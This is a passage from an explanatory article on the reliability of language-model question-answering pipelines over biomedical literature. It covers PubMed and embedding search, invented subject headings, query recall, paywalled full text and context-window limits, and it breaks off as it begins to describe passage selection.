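# Reliability of language-model question answering over full-text biomedical literature: how it fails and how to test it

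## How a literature question-answering pipeline works and what makes it reliable

Biomedical literature question answering is the task of answering a medical or biological question from published research, with references that a reader can check. Several companies sell tools for this, and *Evaluating Eight Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Large Language Models’ Responses to Clinical Questions* (Krump, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) compared eight of them, including OpenEvidence, Elicit and Consensus. All eight combine a search with a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. Without a search, a model's answers may be out of date and its references may be invented. Adding retrieved documents to the model's prompt, the text it receives before it writes, is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Most systems do this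 as a pipeline, a chain of steps from the question to the cited answer in which each step's output is the next step's input.

A demonstration question in *Clinfo.ai* (Lozano, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) concerns a patient who has had a cancer of the bile duct outside the liver removed. It asks whether the patient's outlook is worse if the pathologist finds high-grade dysplasia at the cut edge of the duct. High-grade dysplasia means severely abnormal cells that have not yet invaded surrounding tissue.

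Ideally, a systematic review has already answered the question. In a systematic review, reviewers follow a stated method to gather and screen all the research on a question, judge how well each study was done, extract the results and sometimes pool them statistically. But reviews take an average of 67 weeks, according to a figure cited by Lozano and colleagues, and many questions have no review. Clinicians raise about one question for every two patients they see, and they often give up on a question that takes more than two or three minutes to answer. The pipeline attempts a rough version of the reviewers' work in those few minutes.

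### Searching the literature

Most of the pipelines described here start with PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's free index. *Vibe Medicine* (2026) reports that it holds more than 37 million citations, which are records of articles, usually with abstracts. PubMed often links to full articles but does not contain them, according to the National Library of Medicine's *MEDLINE/PubMed Citations*. PubMed Central, a separate archive, holds the full text of more than 10 million articles by the library's count, including some preprints posted before peer review. For many of the articles it finds, a system can therefore read the abstract but must look elsewhere for the full text.

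PubMed is at heart a keyword search. It joins the terms of a query with AND, so a record has to match every one of them, and a single misspelt or superfluous word can empty the results. A searcher can loosen this with OR between synonyms, or with Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), a controlled vocabulary in which one heading covers the various names for a disease. Saglain (2026), in *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, measured how badly things go without such care. Saglain took 64 scientific claims, each with a known paper that bore on it, and sent them to PubMed almost as written. The search returned the right paper for four of them. (It may have returned other useful papers, so the figure is a floor.)

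Embedding search instead compares texts by meaning. A model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The system converts the question too, and ranks the texts by the cosine of the angle between each text's vector and the question's, which is 1 when the two point the same way. The search can therefore match a question about heart attacks to a passage that mentions only myocardial infarction. But a passage may be close in subject to the question without containing the fact needed to answer it. Some systems use both methods. For example, *Beyond text* (Venkatesh, Sudhakaran and Om Kumar, 2026) combines them to search 1.1 million pieces of text from PubMed Central.

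The text that the search finds has to fit in the model's context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. Tokens are the units in which language models read and write, often a word or part of one. The models that Gumus (2026) ran on a single laptop in *EvidenceAgentBench* had windows of 131,000 to 2 million tokens. *VILLA* (2026) describes 239 papers that were split into 10,327 overlapping pieces of up to 1,000 tokens, or a little under 40,000 tokens per paper without the abstract or references. One paper of that length fits easily in any of these windows, but thirty would exceed most of them.

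### Clinfo.ai: a pipeline that reads abstracts

Clinfo.ai, which Lozano and colleagues released as open-source software in 2023, remains a good example of the basic design. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) describes a system with essentially the same sequence of steps. Clinfo.ai has four steps and uses OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the language tasks.

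1. A model turns the question into a PubMed query. For the surgeon's question it might write *(cholangiocarcinoma OR "bile duct cancer") AND (dysplasia OR "carcinoma in situ") AND margin*. It does this three times from the same prompt with different random seeds, and the system pools everything that the three queries return.
2. A model labels each article as relevant or not relevant to the question. If more than 35 pass, the user can rank and trim them with BM25, a standard keyword-matching score.
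3. A model summarises each remaining abstract with the question in view.
4. A model receives the summaries as a numbered list and writes a synthesis from them, using the numbers as citations. It also produces a one- or two-sentence short answer.

The pooling makes sense because a model's output varies from run to run and each query may find a different part of the literature. This step favors recall (the share of relevant articles that the system finds) over precision (the share of what it finds that is relevant), and the relevance step then removes the irrelevant articles. The separate summaries also help keep the context window manageable, which is why Peasley, Kuplicki and colleagues (2025) built a similar step in *Leveraging Large Language Models and Agent-Based Systems for Scientific Data Analysis*. They noted that a system can produce all the summaries at the same time.

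Each step, however, limits the information available to the next. The model that writes the final answer receives only summaries, not abstracts or full articles, so if a summary drops the words "in patients under 60", no later step can restore them from the source. Lozano and colleagues, who tested the system mainly with automatic metrics, noticed that the models sometimes invented MeSH terms in the first step. An invented term joined with AND can exclude relevant studies.

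### Reading the full article

An abstract is a short, selective summary, so the dose, the subgroup or the side effects may appear only in the article itself. *Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) introduced LitQA2, a test of 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. A system that reads only abstracts can answer these questions correctly only by luck, from memory or from some other source.

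To use full articles, a system has to parse each file into clean text, a step that abstracts don't require. A PDF records where characters sit on a page, and software has to work out the columns, headings and tables from their positions. In early experiments for *Ryze* (2026), general-purpose tools frequently misread gene names, chemical formulae and chart labels. Tables are especially difficult. In *Benchmarking Table Extraction from Heterogeneous Scientific PDF Documents* (2025), the parser GROBID scored 0.67 at locating tables in one collection and 0.16 in another, on a scale where 1 means that the tool finds every table and flags nothing else. *Layout-Guided Masking for GROBID* (2026) introduces an add-on that raised the score above 0.9 on every collection, but the weak point was still the contents of the cells, which hold the numbers in a clinical trial. Data in figures can also be lost.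 The pipeline in *From Chaos to Clarity* (2026) does not extract values from plots, so it would miss what a survival curve shows unless the text repeats it.

How much parsing quality matters depends on the question. Skarlinski and colleagues expected better parsing to raise their LitQA2 scores, but it made no significant difference, probably because the answer was usually in a single passage of prose. They found good parsing crucial for extracting data from tables, though they report this as an impression rather than a measurement.

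Once a system has the text, it can take one of three routes. The first is to put the whole article in the prompt. This discards nothing in advance, although models do not use all parts of a long input equally. It also makes answers harder to check. *Research Design Tracking and Assessment for the Social Sciences* (2026) notes that when a system retrieves a few passages for each question, a reader can compare the answer with those exact passages, whereas a prompt containing the full document does not show the reader which passages to check.

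Another approach is to give the model only selected passages. *OpenExtract* (2026) describes a system that cuts health articles into overlapping pieces of 1,000 tokens, ranks the pieces by embedding similarity to the question and gives the model only the top three. PaperQA2, built by Skarlinski and colleagues, takes the 30 best-ranked passages, has a model summarise each one for the question and score its relevance, and passes on only the best summaries, 15 by default. These 15 summaries take up between 3,000 and 6,000 tokens, whereas 30 passages of the standard size would take up 67,500. The summaries significantly improved accuracy when a strong model wrote them, but when weaker models (GPT-3.5 and Llama 3) wrote them, accuracy was lower than with no summaries.

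The remaining method is segment-wise summarisation, in which the system cuts the article into consecutive segments, summarises each one separately and combines the results. The model reads every segment, so no search is needed to select the relevant parts. But it reads each segment in isolation, and *Automated Summarization of Financial News Using Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that when a key fact spans two segments, neither contains all of it. Suppose the third segment of a trial report defines group B as the patients on a double dose, and the ninth reports more bleeding in group B. A summary of the ninth segment alone cannot connect the bleeding with the dose.

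### Searching more than once

All of these designs can run in a single pass, but then the model cannot stop to retrieve missing information once it starts writing, a flaw that Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) single out in *SoK*. Many newer systems instead work as agents, where the model runs in a loop and chooses on each turn whether to search again, open another document or answer.

The system in *PubMed Reasoner* (Zhang, Liu and Murai, 2026) drafts a query and reads the titles and abstracts it retrieves. It checks whether each MeSH term in the query captures the intended concept, brings in relevant articles and adds anything to the other terms, then revises the query and searches again. After that, it reads articles in small batches and stops once the evidence covers the question.

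An agent that can search repeatedly may still search only once. Saglain gave two small Gemini models up to four searches per claim. They wrote shorter, better queries and found the right paper for about 20% of claims instead of 6%, but one model answered after a single search on 71% of claims and the other on 55%.

### Five properties of a reliable answer

Whatever the design, "reliable" covers several things that can come apart:

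1. The answer is true.
2. It is complete.
3. Its citations support it.
4. It is as certain as the evidence allows, and no more.
5. The system withholds it when the evidence is lacking.

Factuality is whether a statement is true, while faithfulness is whether it follows from the text the model was given, even if that text is wrong. Citation support is a matter of faithfulness because it depends on what the cited document says. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study to support this. The citation looked right, but the study had used that dose to examine how the body handles the drug and did not address the dose's safety.

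To measure completeness, Kim and colleagues split expert answers into must-have statements, single facts that an adequate answer has to include, and counted how many each response contained. Their 200 questions yielded 1,924 such statements, nearly ten per question, so a one-line answer can be true and still omit most of what the reader needs.

Systematic reviewers grade their certainty about a finding from very low to high, commonly with a scheme called GRADE. Gumus scores answers on whether their wording matches the grade: a plain statement for high certainty, "probably" for moderate, "may" for low and "very uncertain" for very low.

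Letting a system decline questions can make its answers more accurate, but it leaves some questions unanswered. PaperQA2 declined 21.9% of the LitQA2 questions and correctly answered 85.2% of the rest, or 66.0% of all the questions. Which figure matters more depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be. A system can also decline too often. When Saglain gave models the results of one poor search, they answered "not enough info" for 59% and 70% of claims, though that was the correct verdict for only 36%.

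An answer can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose a review finds, with low certainty, that a drug prevents two days of migraine a month, and that more patients on the drug stop treatment because of side effects. A pipeline answers, "The drug prevents two days of migraine a month," and cites a real trial that found exactly that. The figure agrees with the best evidence, the citation supports it, and there was enough evidence to justify answering. But the answer is incomplete, because it omits the side effects, and it states as settled something that the reviewers would only say *may* be true. Such overstatement seems to be common. Ill-fitting wording, usually too strong, was the most frequent fault in Gumus's main test of four agents, occurring in 19% to 33% of runs depending on the agent. In most of these runs, the agent had named an acceptable grade of certainty in the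 same answer.

### How errors compound

Suppose the query is sound 95% of the time, the search finds the needed articles 80% of the time, the summaries keep the needed facts 90% of the time, and the synthesis states them correctly 90% of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that trouble at one stage makes trouble at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all four stages succeed is the product:

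0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.62

No single stage's error rate looks alarming, yet something goes wrong on nearly four questions in ten. Improving the weakest stage, search, helps most. Raising its success rate from 80% to 90% increases the share of questions handled without error to 69%, while a perfect query step increases it only to 65%.

This calculation is flawed because the failures are not independent. An obscure question, for example, may cause both the search and the summaries to fail. All four stages would succeed on 80% of questions if the other three failed only on questions that the search had already missed, and on 55% if no question caused more than one stage to fail.

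Later steps can also repair earlier errors or pass them on. A relevance check can discard irrelevant articles, and an agent can rewrite a bad query. But in an example from Kim and colleagues, a search for whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and the model, Llama-3.1-8B, used them in its answer.

A later step can also hide an earlier error. Saglain's agents never saw the right paper for most claims, but when this happened on claims that did have evidence, they still reached the correct verdict 75% of the time, either from other papers or from memory. Kim and colleagues found something similar in GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Its responses contained 66.8% of the must-have statements whose evidence it had retrieved and cited, and 56.4% of those whose evidence the search had missed entirely. About half of that gap was there even when the model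 answered without any retrieval, so missing the evidence had a smaller effect than the full gap suggests.

When the search is poor, a model tends to rely on what it already knows. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 scored above 90% with the right abstract in its prompt, 75.2% with PubMed's top three results and 67.8% with no documents at all. In the worked example, if the model correctly answers half of the questions that the search missed from memory, the share of correct answers rises by ten points, from 62% to about 72%. A test that marks only the final answer would count those extra answers as successes, even though a reader who followed the citations would not find the needed articles.

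## Relevant articles that the search never finds or cannot open

A search can go wrong before it reaches the database if the model misreads the question or leaves out part of it. For example, a user might ask whether apixaban prevents more strokes than warfarin in people over 80 with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Searchers commonly break such a question into four elements, known as PICO: the population (people over 80 with atrial fibrillation), the intervention (apixaban), the comparison (warfarin) and the outcome (stroke). A model that drops the age limit will fetch trials in younger patients. If it drops the comparison, it may fetch trials of apixaban against aspirin. If it takes the question to be about recovery after a stroke, it will search a different literature.

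Those mistakes are visible because the articles are plainly about something else, but a query with too many required terms is harder to notice. If the model requires all four elements, an abstract has to mention the age group, both drugs and stroke, so the search misses a trial that reports strokes only in a table of results. *ReviewPilot* (2026), a system for screening articles and extracting data for systematic reviews, instructs its model to treat an outcome named in the question as a topic of interest, and to make it a required search term only if the user asks for that. Even the population can be missing from an abstract. In *The structural and content aspects of abstracts versus bodies of full text* (2010), software that tags disease names found none in 32 of 97 abstracts, compared with one of the 97 article bodies.

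Models also write queries for the wrong kind of article. Wang, Scells and colleagues (2025), in *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews*, asked ten models to write queries for finding the studies that belong in a review. Several, including GPT-4, required the articles to contain the words "systematic review" or "meta-analysis", which excludes most of the original studies a reviewer wants.

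### Subject headings that exclude studies

Early models often invented MeSH terms like those Lozano and colleagues noticed in Clinfo.ai. In *Can ChatGPT Write a Good Boolean Query for Systematic Review Literature Search?*, Wang, Scells and colleagues (2023) found that 55% of the headings in ChatGPT's queries did not exist, even with the best prompt. Surprisingly, queries with more invented headings were not clearly worse.

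The likely reason is where the headings appeared in the queries. In *(rabies OR "Rabies Disorder"[MeSH])*, the made-up heading adds nothing, but the ordinary word still finds the articles. If the same heading is the only term on one side of an AND, the search should return nothing, because no article is indexed under it. PubMed may instead run a different search from the one the model wrote. According to the University of Nebraska's *Search PubMed, Check Messages, Look at Subsets*, PubMed splits a quoted phrase that it cannot find into single words joined by AND, and ignores any word that appears nowhere in the database. It shows a message when it does this, but a pipeline that collects only the results will miss it. Many typing errors produce no warning, according to the MSK Library's *Common Errors in PubMed Searches*.

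Real headings can exclude articles too. According to the National Library of Medicine (2024), software assigns MeSH headings within 24 hours of an article's arrival, and people then check a subset. Only articles from journals in MEDLINE, the largest part of PubMed, receive headings. A thorough search therefore has to cover records with and without them, as the library's training page *Module 2* advises. Models do not reliably do this. In a case study by Wang and colleagues on immune responses to rabies vaccines, the best model-written query ended with *AND humans[MeSH Terms]*. This filter, apparently meant to remove animal studies, also removes every human study in a journal outside MEDLINE.

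It is less clear how often current models invent subject headings. Neilson and Lê (2026) are tracking this in *A longitudinal study of subject headings created by generative AI models* by giving ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude the same prompts every two weeks.

### How many relevant studies model-written queries find

Researchers usually test a model's search queries by giving the model the title of a published systematic review, running the query it writes on PubMed and comparing the results with the studies that the reviewers included. The table shows average scores on CLEF TAR, a collection of 72 reviews of diagnostic tests. Each model's row uses the prompt that gave it the highest recall, which makes the models look somewhat better than they are. The 2023 ChatGPT, for example, found only 12% to 13% of the studies when its prompt lacked an example of a good query.

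| Who or what wrote the query | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 84.6% | 2.1% |
| ChatGPT, early 2023 | 50.4% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 10.8% |
| OpenAI o1 | 65.5% | 10.8% |
| OpenAI o3 | 74.5% | 8.8% |
| AutoBool (a small model trained for this task) | 83.9% | 5.0% |

The ChatGPT row comes from the 2023 study, the o1 row from the 2025 study, and the other rows from *AutoBool* (Wang, Scells and colleagues, 2026).

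*A Reproducibility and Generalizability Study of Large Language Models for Query Generation* (2024) tried to repeat the ChatGPT result on the same collection but got a recall of no more than 15%. Wang and colleagues traced most of the difference to malformed queries, which the 2024 study had not filtered out. With the same prompt, recall for a version of GPT-3.5 rose from 14% to 51% when they checked each query's syntax, made sure that it returned something, and asked for a new query if it failed. A pipeline can therefore easily catch and repair an empty search, but these checks don't detect a query that returns plausible articles and misses the important one.

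AutoBool learns from the search results themselves. During training, a small open model writes four queries for each review topic, a program runs them on PubMed, and the model receives a reward based on recall *r* and precision *p*. Leaving out a scaling factor and some penalties for broken queries, the version in the table used

reward = r + r × log₁₀₁(1 + 100p).

Precision has little effect on a query's score unless recall is already good. A query with 80% recall and 5% precision scores about 1.11, while one with 30% recall and 20% precision scores 0.50.

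The trained AutoBool model nearly matched the experts' average recall while returning 818 records per review instead of 14,327. That is a large practical gain for a question-answering pipeline, which cannot read 14,000 abstracts in two minutes. But AutoBool was less consistent. Its queries found more than 90% of the studies for 51% of the reviews, compared with 79% for the experts' queries.

CLEF TAR is also old enough that models may have seen its reviews in training. On 1,000 reviews published after November 2024, AutoBool had 70% recall and 3% precision, and o3 had 69% recall and 6% precision. Memorisation could explain some of the drop, but so could the newer set's looser marking, which counted every article cited in a review's results section as an included study.

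Asking the model to identify the PICO elements first has had mixed results. *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (Nasser, 2026) did this with a chain of prompts and reached an average recall of 0.9 on part of another dataset. On the recent reviews, a prompt built around these elements raised GPT-4o's recall from 36% to 44%, but o3 did slightly better when it reasoned freely. In the 2023 study, adding a PICO step to the best ChatGPT prompt lowered recall from 50% to 33%, perhaps because the model turned each element into another required term.

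Running several queries and pooling the results, as Clinfo.ai does, can recover some of the missing studies, but it can also bring in many irrelevant articles. On a second collection, GPT-3.5 reached 64% recall with a multi-step prompt that started from a known relevant study, using the best starting study for each review. Pooling the queries from all the starting studies raised recall to 74%, about the same as the experts, but precision fell to 0.02%, or one relevant article in 5,000, so the relevance step would have to reject nearly everything the search retrieved.

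Finished products have not done better. In *Large Language Models in der systematischen Literaturrecherche*, Klerings (2025) gathered the comparisons available by August 2025. Elicit and Consensus found between 20% and 44% of the relevant studies on average, compared with a median of 88% for human searches. Repeating a prompt in Elicit could also give different results.

Recall is a stricter standard than a clinician's question requires. If ten similar trials agree, a system that misses three of them can still give the right answer. But the answer may be wrong if one of the missed trials is much larger than the rest, or is the only one to report a serious side effect. Recall is the same in both cases because it weights every study equally.

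### Passages on the right topic without the answer

Embedding search doesn't use Boolean logic, so one bad term won't empty the results. But Xiao, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioHarness* that the top-ranked PubMed abstracts can be on the right topic and still lack the answer.

Embedding search represents each passage as a single vector, but the fact a reader needs may be only a few words of the passage. If someone asks what dose of a drug damages the liver, a passage that discusses the drug, liver damage and possible mechanisms at length may rank above one that mentions in passing that liver enzymes rose in patients taking 80 mg. The first passage is closer to the question overall, although only the second helps answer it. Similarly, "reduced mortality" and "did not reduce mortality" may have similar vectors because they are about nearly the same topic.

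Xiao and colleagues try to get around this by having a model make up an abstract that would answer the question, then searching with both the abstract and the original question. The made-up abstract resembles a real one more than a question does. Because its details may be wrong, a reranker (a model that reads the question and a candidate text together and scores the match) then sorts all the results against the original question.

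Keyword search, by contrast, finds an exact gene or drug name but misses a paraphrase, so combining the two methods seems likely to help. Bal and Puhan (2026) tested this in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using 250 questions from BioASQ, a set written by biomedical experts. Each method picked ten passages from a collection of about 40,000. Precision here is the share of those passages that were relevant, and recall is how much of the information needed for the answer they contained.

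| Search method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Embedding and keyword combined | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Embedding, then a reranker | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Embedding with several rewordings of the question | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Embedding, chosen for variety | 0.82 | 0.78 |

Combining the methods made essentially no difference. The 95% confidence intervals for the first three rows overlap on both measures, so the reranker's advantage in precision is uncertain. Rewording the question lowered precision, which was the clearest result. This doesn't contradict the case for pooling queries, because the system kept only ten passages, so any new passage found by rewording had to replace another.

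I expect a search of all of PubMed to score lower, because PubMed has hundreds of times as many records and many more that look relevant but aren't.

GPT-4o-mini both wrote and graded the answers, and the study had no keyword-only condition. The closest evidence on keyword search alone is Saglain's test, in which PubMed rarely found the right paper when the query was a claim in nearly its original wording.

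### Searching full text and reading full text

Discussions of "full text" often fail to distinguish the text a system searches from the text the model then reads. Many PubMed-based pipelines search abstracts and then open the full articles they find, but a system can also search full articles and give the model only the abstracts. A search of abstracts will tend to miss articles whose relevant finding appears only in the body, and giving the model full text cannot help with articles the search missed.

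Lin (2009), in *Is searching full text more effective than searching abstracts?*, compared searches of the abstracts, whole articles and individual paragraphs of 162,259 articles from genomics-related journals. Lin used 36 questions from biologists, such as which drugs are associated with a certain kind of cell abnormality. Human assessors had already marked the paragraphs that answered each question. The paragraph search ranked each article by its best-scoring paragraph.

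Whether whole articles or abstracts gave better search results depended on the ranking method. With the BM25 method, Lin found an average of 6.4 relevant articles in the top 20 results when searching abstracts, but only 3.2 when searching whole articles. With the method used by Lucene, a popular open-source search engine, whole articles did better. Articles averaged 4,148 words after common words such as "the" were removed, compared with 142 for abstracts. Much of the extra text concerns earlier work or speculation, which can distort the ranking.

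Searching paragraphs was more dependable. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as relevant articles move up the ranking, was 0.240 with BM25 and 0.206 with Lucene's method, compared with 0.163 and 0.129 for searching abstracts. Most of the gain came from finding more of the relevant articles rather than from improving the top results. Lin attributes this to articles repeating their key ideas in different words, which gives the search several chances to match the question. Combining paragraph and whole-article scores worked best or about as well as the best alternative.

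Full-text searches also found more in other tests. *Textpresso* (2004) looked for particular kinds of data in 965 articles on a laboratory worm. Searching full text instead of abstracts raised the share of the information that keywords found from 45% to 95%, but lowered precision from 52% to 30%. *Retrieval of Publications Addressing Shared Decision Making* (2015) searched the websites of 15 major medical journals for work on doctors and patients making decisions together. The full-text searches found 1,286 publications, about ten times as many as PubMed did.

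All of these tests used keywords and are more than ten years old. They are good evidence for searching paragraphs, but they don't show how much a modern embedding search would gain from it.

### Articles behind a paywall

A system may find an article but be unable to open its full text. PubMed Central holds roughly 27 full texts for every 100 records in PubMed, which gives a rough idea of how often a pipeline that relies on PubMed Central has to use an abstract instead. This ratio is not the open-access share of the literature, because publishers and universities host other free copies.

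The articles a system can open are not a random sample, because access depends on the journal, the publication date and who paid for the research. For example, Lin notes that the US National Institutes of Health requires public access to the research it funds, so a system limited to free articles will tend to have the full text of more of that research. If open and paywalled studies differ in their patients, treatments or results, the answer will be biased towards the open ones. The direction of that bias may vary between questions.

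Missing full text can bias an answer even if all the studies found the same thing. *Retrieval of Publications Addressing Shared Decision Making* points out that study limitations and adverse drug reactions are less likely to appear in titles and abstracts. For example, ten trials of a drug might all report its benefit in the abstract but mention only in the body that some patients stopped treatment because of nausea. If the system can open only four of the articles, it may write that all ten trials found a benefit and four reported nausea. A reader would conclude that nausea was an occasional problem, even though every trial found it.

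A pipeline can reduce this risk by recording whether it read each article in full and passing that information to the model that writes the answer. The model can then distinguish "the trial reported no nausea" from "the abstract does not mention nausea".

### Finding out what the search missed

Readers can't tell from an answer alone that the search missed a relevant article. If the search misses the largest trial of a drug, the model can still summarise the smaller trials accurately, cite them correctly and reach a confident conclusion. Checking the citations more carefully won't reveal the omission, because the missing trial isn't among them.

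To detect the omission, a tester needs an independent list of relevant articles, such as the studies included in a systematic review. The tester gives the pipeline the review's question, limits the search to articles available when the reviewers searched, and hides the review so that the system cannot copy from it. Suppose the review included 20 studies. If the query returns 14, the relevance step keeps 12, and the system can open 7 in full, search recall is 70%, but the model has the full text of only 35% of the included studies. The tester can also remove the query's required terms one at a time. If a missing trial appears once "stroke" is no longer required, that term was excluding it.

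The review's list of relevant studies can also be incomplete. For one review in *Sensitivity and Precision of Search Strategies* (2026), the conventional expert search found 58% of the relevant studies, while a search built with a word-frequency tool found 84%. In two of the evaluations that Klerings describes, Elicit found a few relevant articles that the reviewers' searches had missed. The list also gives the original query an advantage, because reviewers judged only the articles that it returned. When Wang and colleagues examined ChatGPT's least successful queries in 2023, they found that more than 94% of the articles returned had never been judged. Some of those may have been relevant, so precision measured this way is probably too low. The pipeline's failure to find a listed study is therefore much stronger evidence of a fault than its retrieval of an unlisted article.

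## Articles too long for the model to use well

Even when the search finds the right trial and the system can open its full text, the model can still miss the result. The article may be longer than the context window, so software cuts off the end. It may fit, but the model may overlook one sentence among hundreds. Or the system may give the model only selected passages and leave out the one with the answer. These failures look much the same, since the answer omits a finding or wrongly states that it isn't in the article, but they need different remedies. For example, a larger context window won't help if the selection step left out the passage.

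### How long articles are

In *Fine-tuning and structured prompting strategies for question answering*, Tao, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested models on 150 papers about HIV drug resistance. The median paper had about 23,000 characters, or 5,800 tokens, but the test files left out introductions and reference lists, so complete articles are longer. In *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles*, Koneru, Wu and Rajtmajer (2026) used 2,257 social-science articles that averaged 18,268 tokens even without abstracts, references, tables and figures. By comparison, a 250-word abstract is about 400 tokens, at four characters per token.

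| Text | Tokens | Share of an 8,000-token window | Share of a million-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abstract | 400 | 5% | 0.04% |
| Twenty abstracts | 8,000 | 100% | 0.8% |
| One HIV paper | 5,800 | 73% | 0.6% |
| One social-science article | 18,000 | 2.3 times too long | 1.8% |
| Twenty HIV papers | 116,000 | 14.5 times too long | 12% |
| Twenty social-science articles | 365,000 | 46 times too long | 37% |

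In 2023, the standard version of GPT-4 had a context window of about 8,000 tokens. Some specialist models still have windows that small. *When Cases Get Rare* (2026) lists 8,000 tokens for two medical models built on Llama 3, compared with 400,000 for GPT-5.2 and a million for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison noted that Anthropic had made million-token windows generally available for two of its models. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* announced a window of four million tokens in December 2026.

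A million-token context window easily holds one article and usually holds twenty, but it also has to hold the instructions, any earlier conversation and the model's answer. Long prompts can also cost more. According to Willison, Google charged a higher rate above 200,000 tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI did so above 272,000 for GPT-5.4. Twenty long articles would exceed both thresholds.

### Text that software cuts off

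When the input is too long, some software returns an error, which alerts the developer, but other software drops the excess without warning. Suppose a system has an 8,000-token window, reserves 1,500 tokens for the instructions and the answer, and cuts an 18,000-token article to fit. The model receives the first 6,500 tokens, or 36% of the article, probably the introduction and methods but not most of the results. If someone asks about side effects, the model may report that the text doesn't mention any, which is accurate only for the part it received. Summarising the article in segments avoids this cut but introduces other errors.

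Large context windows have made such cuts rarer when the model writes the answer, but they still happen during search because many embedding models accept far less text. *Effects of Model Choice, Corpus Context, and Post Hoc Correction* compared embeddings of the start, the end and the whole of clinical documents. For three models with a 512-token limit, including the biomedical search model MedCPT, the whole-document embedding was identical to the embedding of the start, because the software discarded everything after token 512 by default. That limit covers about 9% of the median HIV paper, so such a model's embedding of a "full article" would represent little more than the title and abstract.

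Chat products can also hide how much of a document the model receives. Bassan, Amberg and colleagues (2026) warn in *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* that these tools often score the sections of an uploaded file and pass only some of them to the model. They repeatedly asked ChatGPT to derive a safe daily dose of a plasticiser from the same set of uploaded documents. It gave answers of about 14, 25 and 100 mg, and the documents it used to justify them varied. In some runs it overlooked evidence, but in others it weighed or interpreted the same evidence differently, so it's unclear how much of the variation came from the handling of the files.

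### Text that fits but that the model uses poorly

*Lost in the Middle* (Nelson Liu and colleagues, 2023) reported that models used information best when it was near the beginning or end of a prompt. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported that moving the relevant document to the middle could lower GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20 points.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models. They gave each model a question and 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and put that document first, fifth, tenth, fifteenth or last. On 500 English questions, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 6.8 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. A gap of 2.1 points is about ten questions, so some of it may be chance. Most models still did somewhat better when the document with the answer was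 near the start or end than when it was in the middle.

The gaps shrank further when DeepSeek's models reasoned at length before answering. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which reasoning had helped DeepSeek-V3.2. In about two-thirds of them, the model did better at reconciling conflicting documents or identifying the most relevant one.

This task is easier than reading a trial report because Li and colleagues picked the 19 other documents at random. Most had nothing to do with the question, whereas nearly every paragraph of a trial report concerns the same drug and patients. On the long documents in *MGAL* (2026), accuracy was still lowest in the middle of the document for tasks that involved single words or whole paragraphs. Most models did best in the middle when they had to fill in a missing sentence, but they seemed to be matching surface wording rather than following the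 text.

However, a document's position in the input may matter less in a working pipeline than in a test that moves one document around. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found only a marginal effect in realistic retrieval, where the bias affects distracting passages as well as useful ones.

A long input can make a model less reliable, wherever the answer appears in it. Chroma's *Context Rot* tested 18 models in 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on the simple task of copying repeated words. Mai and Attia (2025) point out in *HELM Long Context* that a model that accepts a long input does not necessarily use it well.

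Scores near the million-token limit vary widely between models. In MRCR, a demanding test, the model must reproduce the reply to a specified one of eight similar requests hidden in a long conversation. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives scores of 76% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 24.5% for Gemini 3 Pro at a million tokens, and 36.6% for GPT-5.4 on inputs between 512,000 and a million. A newer version can score much higher or much lower than its predecessor. According to CodingFleet (2026), GPT-5.5 raised OpenAI's score to 74.0%, but Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 32.2%.

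Finding a fact in a long text is easier for a model than reasoning about it. Subquadratic's new model scored 92.6% at four million tokens on RULER, which consists largely of search and tracing tasks, but 68% on LongBench v2, which requires more reasoning.

These results matter most for a pipeline that loads hundreds of articles at once. A single article takes up less than 2% of a million-token window, and Tao and colleagues found no significant relationship between a paper's length and a model's accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and method. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B with a detailed prompt, which did worse on a few papers of more than 50,000 characters. (Accuracy did fall with length in MedEvidence, a test that draws on systematic reviews.)

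*Lost in the Haystack* found that models have more trouble finding a relevant passage among distracting text when the passage is short. This is a problem for questions about harms, since a trial report may mention a rare side effect in only one sentence.

Even abstracts can overload a model if there are enough of them. Galat and Molla-Aliod's BioASQ system, described in *LLM Ensemble for RAG* (2025), could retrieve up to 10,000 abstracts, but it did not produce adequate answers until a reranker reduced the set to 300. Full abstracts also generally produced worse answers than snippets chosen by experts, partly because the models had difficulty putting lists and short facts in the required format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet handled the long inputs better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, even though its context window was smaller.

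### How passage selection works and what cutting breaks

Passage selection avoids long inputs by giving the model only the parts of an article that look relevant. It usually has four steps:

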